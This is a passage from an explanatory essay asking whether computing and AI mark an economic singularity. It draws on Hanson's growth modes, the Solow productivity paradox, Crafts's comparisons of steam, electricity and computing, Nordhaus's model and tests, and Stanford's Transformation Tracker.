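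Much of what happens after couples meet has also stayed the same. Couples who met online break up about as often as others, though Rosenfeld and colleagues note that they marry sooner. Online dating somewhat changed who married whom. In the county data, dating websites reduced people's tendency to marry partners with a similar education, while a 1% rise in app use increased the share of same-race couples by 0.064%. But Ershov and colleagues found little effect on traditional gender roles within couples.

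American courtship had also changed greatly before the internet. Rosenfeld describes dating as an innovation of the early twentieth century. A man collected a woman from her home and took her to dinner, a dance or a film, a custom that spread with cities and then with cars. Historians treat this as an important change in private life, but few would say that it created a new form of society by itself.

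A new form of society requires many customs to change together and to depend on one another. This happened with farming, when stored grain and fixed fields made larger settlements possible, which brought new kinds of property, government and war. An American who meets a spouse through a dating app may still have the same employer, landlord and senator as before. If the apps closed, people would have to find partners in other ways, but companies and courts would continue much as they were.

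The best reason to see the dating figures as part of a larger change is that other intermediaries lost their roles at about the same time. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this "disintermediation", the removal of the person in the middle, and compare the friend who makes introductions with the travel agent who books flights. Castells would expect both, because a network lets strangers deal with each other directly. But a company has usually replaced the person. Match Group owns several of the most popular dating services and decides which strangers each user sees. This is closer to Winner's forecast that computing would increase the power of large organisations than to the free exchange that enthusiasts of the 1980s expected.

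### Printing and the telegraph

Historians have had a similar argument about printing. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that they had overlooked a revolution. Scribes introduced new errors with each copy, so knowledge tended to decay. Printers could issue hundreds of identical copies and correct them in the next edition. This allowed astronomers in different countries to compare the same tables and made texts much harder to lose. Eisenstein thought that this permanence made the Renaissance last when earlier revivals of learning had faded, and that printing helped both the Reformation and modern science. Within about fifty years of Gutenberg's first books, more than 200 European towns had presses.

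Eisenstein's critics accepted that printing mattered but questioned how abrupt and automatic its effects were. In a 1980 review, the historian Anthony Grafton argued that she had exaggerated the contrast with the manuscript age, when booksellers already ran a busy trade and scholars already compared and corrected texts. Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often pirated, altered or full of mistakes, and that readers had little reason to trust them. In his view, the permanence that Eisenstein attributed to the press came from generations of work by printers, authors and licensing authorities to make books reliable.

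The same criticism applies to claims about what "the internet" does. In the county data, dating websites increased divorces while dating apps reduced them, even though both run on the same network. The results depended on what companies built and how people used it.

Researchers have also studied printing and the telegraph in similar ways to internet access. Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. He found that the cities with a press grew about 60% faster over the following century, though they had grown no faster before it arrived. Claudia Steinwender, in *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018), found that the Atlantic cable of 1866 cut the average gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool by about a third.

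The telegraph affected the cotton trade almost immediately because merchants already wanted the news and knew what to do with it. It affected family life far less, since few households could afford to send telegrams regularly. Printing changed many more areas of life, but slowly. The Reformation began about 65 years after Gutenberg started printing, and the public has had the web for only about 35.

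## Whether computing changed the rate of economic growth

Economic output can be used to compare computing with farming and steam. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled world history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. According to the rounder figures in his later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Hanson calls the shifts to farming and industry singularities, meaning overwhelming departures from earlier trends.

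### Computing and the growth modes

By this measure, the world has had at least two singularities, and neither was computing. Hanson groups computers with fire, writing and plastics, as innovations far less powerful than whatever caused the shifts to farming and industry. He argues that even an enormous improvement to one part of a large system usually helps the whole only a little. For example, the power of personal computers at a given price doubled every couple of years, but people writing letters on them noticed only a small improvement from one model to the next.

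To match the two earlier changes, computing would have had to make growth 60 to 250 times faster, so that the world economy doubled every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which doesn't follow from his own ratios.) Computing did not even halve the doubling time from 15 years to seven and a half, which would require world output to grow by nearly 10% a year. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, output grew by nearly 5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3% a year over the rest of the century. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 14 or 15 years to about 23 while computers were spreading. Much of the earlier speed came from Europe and Japan rebuilding after the war, so computers did not necessarily slow growth, but they did not start a new growth mode.

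Under Hanson's theory, computing could instead be the start of a new growth mode, in which case the singularity is still to come. He expects a new mode to begin as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and to raise total growth only once it has become a large part. He tentatively suggests that the industrial mode began with organised science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Computer hardware, which had doubled every year or two for decades when he wrote, could be the beginning of the next mode. But most fast-growing activities never become large enough to raise total growth, because the size of the surrounding economy eventually limits them.

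### How reliable the early figures are

Nobody measured economic output in 5000 BC, as the grant-maker Coefficient Giving notes in an essay on long-run growth. Hanson had 54 data points covering two million years. Most came from DeLong, who estimated early output from population estimates by assuming a simple relation between the rate of population growth and output per person. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two newer population estimates from genetics, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

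The foragers' doubling time depends mainly on the population estimates for the start and end of the period. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million is a factor of 400, or 8.6 doublings, and two million years divided by 8.6 is about 230,000. If there were only 1,000 people at the start, the doubling time falls to about 170,000 years. If there were 100,000, it rises to about 375,000. So even if the starting estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the forager population doubled roughly 200 to 400 times more slowly than the farming population. It is much less certain that growth was steady. The genetic evidence is compatible with steady growth, but populations may have risen and crashed many times.

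The number of modes also depends on the equation. Hanson first added four exponential curves together and got doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He found it hard to interpret the 58-year curve, which seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He then tried three curves and joined each new one to the old with the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a larger value of a makes the new mode take over more suddenly. The doubling times were now 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Hanson preferred this version, but it has not done well since. It has industry overtaking the older economy only in 2020, when world output should have been growing by about 5.7% a year and still speeding up. The actual rate in the years before the pandemic was between 3% and 4%. The familiar 15-year figure comes from the version he liked less.

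Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could also reflect continuous acceleration. If so, there were no separate modes and no past singularities of Hanson's kind. Hanson's four curves fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, which represents continuous acceleration, but the four curves also have more adjustable numbers. The choice makes little difference for computing, because recent growth has been too slow to fit either a new mode or the hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004.

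### The Solow paradox

World output combines countries at very different stages, so economists looking for the effects of computing usually study US labour productivity (output per hour worked). In 1987 the growth theorist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox.

The table shows the record since 1947. The earlier figures are from Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). The later ones are official figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

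| Period | Yearly growth in US labour productivity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.7% | Syverson |
| 1974–94 | 1.5% | Syverson |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | Syverson |
| 2005–15 | 1.3% | Syverson |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Late 2019 to September 2026 | 2.2% | The Tribune |

Solow made his remark when productivity was growing slowly. Productivity growth nearly doubled in the mid-1990s, as companies connected their computers and the web spread, but even then it was only about as fast as in 1947–73, when few firms owned a computer. It slowed again from about 2005, before the financial crisis, so the crisis can't have started the slowdown.

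Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, estimated how much of this growth came from information capital (computers, software and communications equipment). They used growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of each kind of capital by the share of national income it earns. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2001), gives the figures. Between 1974 and 1990 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 29% a year but earned only 1% of income, so it added about 0.29 percentage points a year to growth. This explains a good deal of Solow's puzzle, because even a technology that doubles every three years can have little effect on growth while it remains a small part of the economy.

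Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives a revised version of their estimates:

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of more information capital | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Efficiency gains in producing it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing accounted for half of productivity growth when Solow made his joke in 1987 and almost three-quarters of it in the late 1990s. The contribution of everything else hardly changed, so almost all of the acceleration came from computing.

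These are gross contributions. A firm that had not bought computers might have bought other machines that also raised output, so growth accounting cannot show how fast the economy would have grown without computing. Computing may also have kept growth going while older sources of it ran out. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites a similar view from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects advanced AI and its predecessors to be a major source of the existing growth trend rather than an addition to it.

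Kurzweil expected faster growth, writing in 2001 that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. According to FAI, growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years from 2002 to 2024: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has picked up again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in August 2026 that productivity grew by 2.1% in 2025. According to The Tribune, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures are volatile, and the gain over the year to September was again 2.1%. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the government later raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, so the quarterly productivity figure may have been too low. Productivity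 has grown by about 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is clearly faster than in the previous business cycle but close to the Bureau's average of 2.1% since 1947.

Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity growth. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He explains the timing with a "J-curve". A company that spends a year retraining staff and reorganising its work pays for many hours of labour that add nothing to measured output, so its productivity first looks worse than it is and later rises quickly. He thinks the United States has begun to see the gains, but he wants several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment,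 productivity or inflation. The official figure published in August was 2.1%, well below Brynjolfsson's estimate, so there is less growth to attribute to AI.

Software in general has a much clearer effect. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, attribute about half of American labour productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration after 2017, to making and using software. Industries that produce software make up only about 6% of the nonfarm economy but supplied more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity, the output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

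AI's part in this is hard to isolate because national accounts don't list it separately, but count it under software, computing equipment and data. A company that rents an AI system over the internet usually records the rent as a running cost, not an investment, so some of the capital it uses does not appear in its own industry's figures. Bontadini and colleagues also warn that a few developers make most of the investment in leading AI models, so national totals may reflect those developers better than the businesses that use AI. However, chatbots cannot have started the acceleration, which began about five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

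### Electric motors and the long delay

The best-known explanation for the Solow paradox is that new technologies take time to raise productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Around 1900, two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about another twenty years to reach half.

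Factory owners had little reason to switch to electricity quickly. A typical factory had one large steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but left the shafts, belts and layout unchanged. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But they first had to learn how to do this, and they often waited until their old buildings wore out.

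According to Crafts, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the 1920s. Using estimates by David and Wright, he attributes 2.4 percentage points of the later figure to unit drive.

David's comparison fits the acceleration in productivity that began about five years after he published it, but the slowdown after 2004 is harder to reconcile with it. Syverson replied in a 2013 article, *Will History Repeat Itself?*, that productivity in the age of electrification also rose in more than one burst, with a slow period in the 1920s and early 1930s between two faster ones. If computing follows the same course, the recent improvement could be the start of its second burst. But electrification is only one precedent, and David himself warned against taking the comparison too literally.

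### Gordon's case for the earlier inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks computing mattered less than earlier inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicine and the telephone transformed almost every part of life between 1870 and 1970. Computing mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while food, clothing, housing and transport changed much less. By his estimates, total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970, by 0.57% between 1970 and 1994, by 1.03% between 1994 and 2004, and by 0.40% in the decade after that. Gordon thinks the faster growth around 2000 was most of the gain computing would bring. He argued that a shortage of fundamental inventions may slow growth in leading countries. Nordhaus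 lists this forecast among the pessimistic ones.

In an earlier paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), Gordon asked readers to choose between two packages. The first had running water and indoor toilets but only the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with internet access, while the second added everything invented since 2002 but had no running water or indoor toilets. He expected almost everyone to choose the first. The choice shows how much plumbing matters, but it compares plumbing only with ten years of new gadgets, because both packages include the computer and the internet.

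His productivity figures are stronger evidence. They show only one decade of faster growth from computing, at little more than half the pace that the earlier inventions sustained for fifty years. They don't rule out further gains, since electricity's best years began about four decades after the first power stations. But if a burst of productivity growth is enough to make a singularity, the period from 1920 to 1970 is a better candidate than the age of the internet.

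### Whether statisticians missed the gains

Productivity may have grown faster than the statistics suggest, although American statisticians do adjust computer prices for quality when they calculate growth. If a computer doubles in power and its price stays the same, they record more output. This adjustment weakens an example that FAI quotes from Kurzweil. The computer he used as a student cost about $3.1 million in 1963, and the economic statistics counted that amount, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful counts for only the few hundred dollars its owner paid. Free online services are a more serious problem, because they have no price to adjust.

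Measurement errors can explain a slowdown only if they grew. If the statistics always missed one percentage point of growth, true growth would have fallen from 3.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 2.3% in 2005–15, the same 1.5-point drop as in the official figures.

Syverson's 2017 article tested the idea in four ways:

- Dozens of countries had a slowdown. If statisticians were missing the output of information technology, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that make or use more of it, but he found no such pattern.
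- Without the slowdown, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. Estimates of the value that people get from internet services beyond what they pay fall far short of that.
- If the missing output came from the industries that make and supply information technology, they must have grown several times as fast as the official figures show.
- Workers who produce free services still earn wages, so national income should exceed measured output. It did, but the gap opened before the slowdown, and it came from unusually high profits instead of wages.

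None of these tests is conclusive alone. For example, a country could benefit from American software without using an unusually large amount of it, and the value of free services is hard to estimate. Together, the tests make it unlikely that mismeasurement explains more than a small part of the slowdown.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official prices of computers and communications equipment, which they thought had fallen faster than the statistics showed. The correction raised estimated productivity growth in both 1995–2004 and the years after. It raised growth more in the earlier period, when the United States made more of this equipment at home, so the slowdown became slightly worse. They accepted that smartphones and free services benefit people a great deal, mostly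 by improving their leisure, but they estimated that these gains were too small to make up for slower growth in the market economy.

Both studies are about the slowdown after 2004, and neither shows that the statistics capture everything computing has done. But Gordon argues that official figures also missed much of the value of electric light, clean water and longer lives, so correcting the figures for every invention might not make computing's contribution look larger relative to that of earlier inventions.

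### Steam, electricity and computing

Crafts applied the same growth accounting to three general-purpose technologies, which are technologies used across most of the economy that keep improving and prompt further inventions. His 2001 paper gives these results:

| Technology | Country and period | Percentage points a year | As a share of growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
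| Steam | Britain, 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam | Britain, 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity | United States, 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing and communications | United States, 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computing and communications | United States, 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Computing and communications | United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

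Computing contributed more to growth than steam had in every period, even before the boom of the late 1990s. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computing so soon.

The comparison with electricity is closer than the table suggests. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but nobody has done the same for electric motors or steam engines. Without that adjustment, computing's contribution in 1974–90 would be roughly 0.2 points lower, about the same as electricity's over 1899–1929. However, the electricity figures include spillovers, such as the gains from redesigning factories, which Crafts could not measure for computing. Steam remains behind even with his most generous allowance for spillovers, which adds 0.22 points and would bring its contribution to 0.48 in 1830–60.

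Steam was slow to affect the economy because early engines were expensive to run. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but by 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied only as much power in total as its waterwheels, 160,000 horsepower. Crafts cites an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that, without Watt's invention, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. High-pressure engines became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s, with better boilers. By the early twentieth century, steam engines needed about a fifteenth as much coal as pre-Watt engines to do the same work.

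In the revised estimates of 2003, steam's contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870. Crafts gives the delay after Watt's invention as about 80 years in that paper and about 100 in the published version, Crafts (2004). The two figures correspond to the start and end of the peak period. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) again finds long delays for steam and electricity. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* summarises its reasons: engineers improve a technology bit by bit, equipment becomes cheaper only gradually, and firms take time to reorganise. The IMF (2025) cites Crafts's work on steam in discussing how long AI might take to affect the economy.

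A small contribution in the early decades therefore doesn't rule out a historic transition. Britain was already industrialising in 1800, but an economist who measured only the effect of Watt's engine would have found almost nothing. Steam began to matter most around 1850, 81 years after Watt's patent. Computing reaches the same age in 2026, if it is counted from the completion of ENIAC. If the web is a separate technology, it is only 35 years old, the age steam reached in 1804.

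But steam was only one part of the industrial revolution. In Crafts's figures, the British economy grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. Growth had nearly tripled before steam contributed much, because cotton machinery, canals, new ironmaking methods and a larger labour force were all adding to it. Output per worker, which had hardly been growing, also rose by more than 1% a year in the last of these periods. Nothing similar has happened in the age of computing. American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, slower than in the quarter-century after the Second World War.

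## An economic model of a computing-driven singularity, and its tests

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both computer science and economics, predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to keep rising without much acceleration. Nordhaus thinks that if the first forecast came true, the second would probably be wrong. In 2015 he circulated a growth model, revised in 2017 and published in 2021, that sets out the conditions under which computing would speed up the whole economy without limit. For practical purposes, he counts economic growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

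### Why cheap computing is not enough

The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of trillions, but as Nordhaus puts it, "the economy does not run on bits alone". A bakery needs flour, ovens, electricity and staff as well as software. If its software becomes free, the bakery saves only what it used to spend on software, unless it can use software in place of some of the other things it pays for.

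The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 1.25, a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to labour leads firms to use about 1.25% more computing per worker. Use rises by more than the price falls, so computing takes a larger share of their spending. If the elasticity is 0.8, use rises by only 0.8% and the share shrinks. If it is exactly 1, the two changes cancel and the share stays the same.

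The same reasoning applies to consumers. The economist William Baumol observed that goods and services whose productivity hardly improves, such as live music, become relatively expensive. If people keep buying them anyway, these slow sectors take a growing share of spending and drag down overall growth. Nordhaus considers the opposite case, in which people switch readily to whatever becomes cheap. In an economy that produces only information and handicrafts, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes each year by

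(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity and h₁ and h₂ are the rates of productivity growth in information and handicrafts. With an elasticity of 1.25 and rates of 10% and zero, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Starting from 2% of consumption, information would reach about 2.6% after a decade, which is close to what happened to American spending on computers after 2000. The shift adds only 0.06 percentage points to the yearly growth of consumption.

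Consumers' choices can also raise growth only so far, because even if people came to spend all their money on information, their consumption could grow only as fast as productivity in the information sector. Overall, American consumers have not shifted their spending that way. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across as many as 90 categories of goods and services between 1929 and 2013, and found that the categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending. Internet access was an exception. Its relative price fell by 5.4% a year between 1990 and 2012, while its share of spending grew by 24.7% a year. The price of video equipment fell twice as fast, but its share shrank.

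### The model

Production has no such ceiling, because computers can help to make more computers. In Nordhaus's model, the economy makes a single product that people either consume or invest. It does so with information capital and one other input, which he calls labour but which also stands for everything else:

Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY − δK

Y is output, K is the stock of information capital, and L is labour, which grows at the rate n. A is the productivity of information capital, which improves at a constant rate h, so AK is the "effective" amount of it. The economy invests a fraction s of its output, and capital wears out at the rate δ (delta). The growth rate of output is then

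g = α(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α)n

where α (alpha) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income. Growth is thus an average of the growth of effective capital, which is fast, and of labour, which is slow, with capital's share as the weight. If effective capital keeps growing faster than labour, the elasticity decides what happens to that weight:

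| Elasticity | Capital's share in the long run | Growth rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | falls to zero | n |
| One | stays constant | n + αh/(1 − α) |
| Above one | rises to 100% | h + sY/K − δ, with Y/K = c·e^(ht) |

When the elasticity is below one, the economy eventually grows no faster than its labour force, and output per person stops rising. Better computers then make no difference, because shortages of other inputs limit growth. When the elasticity is exactly one, growth is steady. With a capital share of one third and improvement of 10% a year, output per worker grows by 5% a year.

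When the elasticity is above one, labour gradually stops mattering and output becomes proportional to effective capital (Y = cAK, where c is a constant). Each unit of capital produces more every year, and part of the extra output buys more capital. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the 2015 version, that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

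Output remains finite at every date, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) criticises Nordhaus for not distinguishing this kind of growth from growth that reaches infinity at a particular date. Growth can reach infinity in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a model in which machines improve by learning from data that the economy generates. More output yields more data and more capital, and each makes the other more useful. Either alone gives only finite growth, but together they can push output to infinity in finite time.

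### A thousandfold increase

Suppose that effective information capital grows a thousandfold relative to labour, starting from a capital share of one third. If the elasticity stays constant, the new share follows from

α/(1 − α) = α₀/(1 − α₀) × x^((σ − 1)/σ)

where α₀ is the old share and x is the increase, here 1,000. At the start, capital earns half as much as labour, so the first ratio on the right is 0.5. With an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and 1,000 to the power of 0.2 is about 4. Capital now earns twice as much as labour, a share of about 67%. With an elasticity of 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, the ratio falls to about 0.09, and capital's share drops to about 8%.

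The table also shows output per worker as a multiple of its starting level, and what happens if effective capital grows another 1,000-fold.

| Elasticity | Capital's share after 1,000-fold growth | Output per worker | Capital's share after million-fold growth | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8% | 3.6 | 2% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 33% | 10 | 33% | 100 |
| 1.25 | 67% | 31 | 89% | 7,500 |

At 0.8, even an infinite amount of computing would raise output only about fivefold. At 1.25, the second thousandfold increase in computing multiplies output by nearly 240, far more than the first does.

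The result also depends on the starting share, and computers and software account for much less than a third of national income. If they began at 5%, the same thousandfold increase would raise their share to only 17%, even with an elasticity of 1.25.

An extreme example of a small starting share is the work of "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Nineteenth-century employers valued them highly, but calculating machines later took over their work almost completely. Sums were such a tiny part of the economy that automating them could not make the whole economy take off.

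Nordhaus ran his own simulation with a constant labour force, improvement of 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth took off after about 70 years. The economy passed his threshold of 20% a year when capital's share reached about 80%. Raising the share from one third to that level requires effective capital to grow about 33,000-fold relative to labour, which would take some 110 years through better machines alone. The simulated economy gets there sooner because it also invests part of its growing output in more machines.

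Wages also rise in the simulation, and by year 80 they are growing 200% a year, even as workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. This wage growth depends on treating all workers alike. If machines could fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages would fall along with the price of machines.

Nordhaus argues that energy and materials need not stop such growth long before then, because the amount needed for each unit of output can fall as fast as output rises. ENIAC used about 150 kilowatts, while a modern desktop computer uses about 75 watts and needs roughly ten trillion times less power for the same rate of calculation. The argument works well for calculation, but such reductions are harder to imagine for food or housing, and the model applies to the whole economy.

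### Six tests on American data

If the United States were on the accelerating path, its economic statistics should show several things besides faster growth. Nordhaus's 2017 revision has six tests, using data that end between 2012 and 2015:

| What the model predicts | Data | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above one | 1948–2014 | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous |
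| Productivity growth that speeds up | 1890–2014 | A peak in the 1950s, then a slowdown | Negative |
| A rising share of income for capital | 1948–2015 | Up by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital that grows ever faster relative to output | 1960–2012 | A slight fall in capital relative to output | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | 1960–2012 | Up from about 5% to about 10% | Weakly positive |
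| Unmeasured progress in computing that shows up as productivity growth in other industries | 1987–2014 | No general acceleration | Negative |

The first test concerns the elasticity, the most important number in the model, which the data barely constrain. Published estimates range from about 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 for many countries together. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if technology has favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if it has steadily favoured one of them. The elasticity is hard to estimate because capital's share of income can rise either when machines easily replace workers or when technology makes machines more useful for some other reason, and the two look much the same in the statistics.

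Estimates for information capital alone are higher. Nordhaus estimated about 1.6 for information-processing equipment over 1929–2015, because its share of all capital rose while its price fell. But for 2000–2015, when much of the world came online, the estimate was only 0.7, and 0.6 for computers. The estimate for software remained above one, at 1.25.

The two positive results suggest a distant singularity at best. If capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement problems may account for part of the increase. But if the model is right, the share should rise faster as growth accelerates, so it would reach 80% sooner than this straight-line projection implies.

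Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. Computing also explains less of its past rise than it seems to, because Nordhaus's measure includes films, other entertainment and all research and development, even for drugs and engines. Information-processing equipment and software together rose from 1.8% of private capital in 1960 to 5.2% in 1990, but their share was still only 5.3% in 2012, after two decades in which the web spread. Companies bought far more computing power, but its price fell almost as fast as their purchases grew.

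The sixth test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official figures miss an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002, so much of any missed gain should appear in the industries that use the technology. If statisticians underrate a better booking system, for example, the airline that uses it still fills more seats, and measured productivity rises in air transport. Nordhaus looked for such gains in industries whose output is easy to measure. Total factor productivity grew by 7.6% a year between 1987 and 2014 in computers and electronics, but by no more than 2.7% in any other industry.

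The test leaves out what consumers buy for themselves, which Nordhaus puts at about 2.5% of the economy. He calculates that underestimating productivity growth in this part of the economy by ten percentage points a year would lower the national figure by only 0.025 points, but the correct result is 0.25 points. Even that would explain only a sixth of the slowdown in labour productivity after 2004, and Nordhaus considers the ten-point error an upper limit.

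Nordhaus changed some of his tests between the 2015 version of the paper and the final version, published in 2021. In 2015 he used the prices of capital goods and the growth of wages instead of the elasticity and the search for unmeasured gains, and both tests were negative. Real wages, for example, rose by 2.0% a year in the 1990s but by 1.1% a year between 2000 and 2013. The two positive tests were the same in both versions. Nordhaus concluded in both that the singularity is not near, and in 2021 he called that conclusion tentative.

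### Stanford's tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a dashboard that continues this work with current data. It was first called the Takeoff Tracker and is now the Transformation Tracker. It is meant to detect an economic transformation at least as significant as the industrial revolution but much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026).

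The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It dropped unmeasured productivity because no regular series exists yet, though it plans to add one. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could push it either way. Nordhaus's equations support this last decision. Once the economy runs almost entirely on information capital, each unit of capital produces more every year, so the ratio falls. If statisticians count capital in effective units instead, the ratio levels off. Neither case produces the accelerating rise that his fourth test requires.

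The tracker has twelve indicators. New ones include interest rates, energy use and the share of a product's price that goes to capital across its whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% in electronics, machines would in effect be making machines without any paid human work.

To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far it normally strays from that trend. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, on the assumption that the indicator has only fluctuated around its 2010 level. If the latest one-year average is higher than at least 95% of the simulated values, the lab calls it strong evidence of transformation. Between 80% and 95% is mild evidence, and 20% or less is contradictory evidence. These were the grades on 1 July 2026:

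| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; capital's share along the supply chain, both in electronics and in the industry where it is highest; energy consumption |
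| Contradictory | None |

The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the twelve indicators were above the neutral range, whereas only two or three would be there by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But the indicators that measure growth directly were all neutral.

Even the two strong results show only that the trends Nordhaus found are continuing, not that AI has accelerated them. If capital's share of income had risen steadily from 30% in 1997 to 35% in 2010 and 41% in 2026, it would have followed its old trend exactly. The lab would still compare it with a range centred on 35%, and would probably grade it as strong evidence. The lab chose this method deliberately, because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence of transformation, and it says that both strong indicators are continuing their historical rise.

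Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found only small effects of AI on productivity so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, despite a steep rise in investment in data centres.

### A threshold that gives no warning

The main objection to both sets of tests is that a singularity might begin suddenly, with no trace in earlier data. In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 from the first year, so capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off. But the elasticity might jump when machines acquire some last essential ability, and Nordhaus accepts that it need not be constant over time.

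If an office uses software to prepare every contract but needs a person to check each one, it can complete only as many contracts as its staff can check, however fast the software becomes. Software is then a poor substitute for labour, and further improvements to it hardly increase output. If the software can also check contracts reliably, the office no longer needs the staff, and its output can rise with its computing power.

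The tests would be misleading for a whole economy in that position. With an elasticity of 0.8, better machines reduce capital's share of income and bring economic growth closer to the growth rate of the labour force. Several of the tests would therefore give more negative results as the machines approached the threshold, and an economist who extrapolated those trends just before the takeoff would forecast stagnation.

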